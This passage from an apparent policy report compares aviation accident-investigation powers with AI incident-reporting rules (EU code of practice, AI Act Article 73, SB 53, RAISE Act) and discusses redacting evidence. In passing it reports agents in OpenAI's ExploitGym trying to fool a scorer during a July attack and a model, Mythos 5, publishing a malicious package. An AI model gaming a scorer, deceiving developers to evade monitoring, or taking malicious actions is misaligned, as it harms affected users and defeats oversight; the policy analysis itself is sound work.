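Boards also protect what people tell them. Annex 13 restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings for other purposes, unless a designated authority decides that disclosure matters more than the harm to future investigations. In Australia, a person must answer the ATSB's questions even if the answer is incriminating, but a court can't use that answer against them. US law keeps the NTSB's report out of lawsuits for damages. OpenAI's staff have no comparable protection. Lawsuits are likely, so the company's lawyers would probably advise them to say very little.

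Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The NTSB follows the same principle, although readers could see blame in its Tempe report, where the probable cause begins with the operator's failure to watch the road. Arizona prosecutors brought a separate criminal case against her. Keeping the investigation separate from the prosecution lets a board ask frank questions without deciding anyone's punishment. An AI company investigating itself can't offer that separation, because it can dismiss the engineers it questions.

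### What the law requires in an incident report

Legal duties to report AI incidents are much weaker than these powers. The table covers the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the serious-incident rules in Article 73 of the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | First report due | Does it require a timeline? | Does it require preserved logs? | Does it give outside investigators access? |
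|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes: start and end dates, the chain of events and a root cause analysis | In part: incident documentation for at least five years | No |
| EU AI Act, article 73 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not explicitly, but the provider must investigate | In part: no changes that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before the authorities know of them | Regulators only |
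| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No: the date and a short, plain description | No | No |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | No: the date and a short, plain description | No | No |

The EU code comes closest to requiring the kind of reconstruction described here. It is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, and companies can follow it to meet the AI Act's duty to document and report serious incidents involving the most capable models. A report must describe the chain of events that led to the incident, directly or indirectly. It must also include a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

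But the code doesn't define a "chain of events". A company could write one paragraph that doesn't cite a record for each event, mark which events it inferred, or include decisions by its staff. It could also document the incident with a summary, keep that for five years, and delete the complete transcripts.

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, so it will have little practical effect until the postponed rules for those systems apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. Its requirement to inform the authorities before altering the evidence is worth copying elsewhere, because an engineer who hurriedly patches a faulty agent may prevent more harm but also destroy the only version that behaves that way.

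Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, request access to a model and its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. These powers are for checking compliance and investigating broad risks, and they do not establish a standing investigator for incidents.

SB 53 may not have covered the July attack. Most of its definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these. The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion might not apply, but OpenAI could argue that agents trying to fool an imaginary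 scorer were not deceiving the company. If the law did require a report, the public might still not see it, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

### Reasons for withholding records

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Privacy is a third reason, because the transcripts of the July attack contain other people's credentials and, presumably, data from private databases. Publishing them in full would repeat some of the harm.

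Privacy and security are good reasons not to publish raw transcripts, but much weaker reasons to withhold them from an investigator working on the company's premises. Copies that leave the premises carry more security risk. METR had two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes that nobody reached sensitive information. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that working inside the company can give evaluators deeper access under stronger security controls. This seems the right arrangement for investigating an agent incident, provided that somebody outside the company also holds a checkpoint of the records, as Zhao and colleagues recommend.

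Trade secrets are harder to accommodate, because the secret may be part of the cause. OpenAI had trained its main model to be persistent and to collaborate, and both traits could plausibly have contributed. An investigator needs further details of that training to explain the behaviour, but a competitor would want those details most. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the context it removed from METR's report would have changed the explanation.

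Redaction does the most damage where the evidence is ambiguous. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its October assessment had several plausible interpretations, so readers must accept or reject METR's interpretation without seeing the evidence behind it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement, because the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra, one of METR's three investigators at OpenAI, was writing in a personal capacity. The argument applies just as well to incidents, because investigators of agent failures also lack settled methods and can improve the ones they use only if others can check their work.

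US law already has a compromise for accidents. The NTSB can publish a company's trade secrets to protect health and safety, usually after notifying the company and letting it comment. It never releases the audio from a cockpit voice recorder, but it publishes a written transcript of the parts it considers relevant. The company or crew may object in both cases, but the board decides. A similar rule for the July attack would have let METR decide which passages of reasoning the public needed to read, and how many.

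Without such a law, investigators can still insist that redactions never remove a whole row from the timeline. The entry can keep its time, actor and record type, and state why the rest is missing, such as "training details, withheld by OpenAI". Readers then know where the gap is and can judge which conclusions depend on it. Some records may need less redaction than this. Anthropic released the transcript in which Mythos 5 published its malicious package so that others could build on its analysis, and anyone who doubts the company's explanation can start from the transcript.
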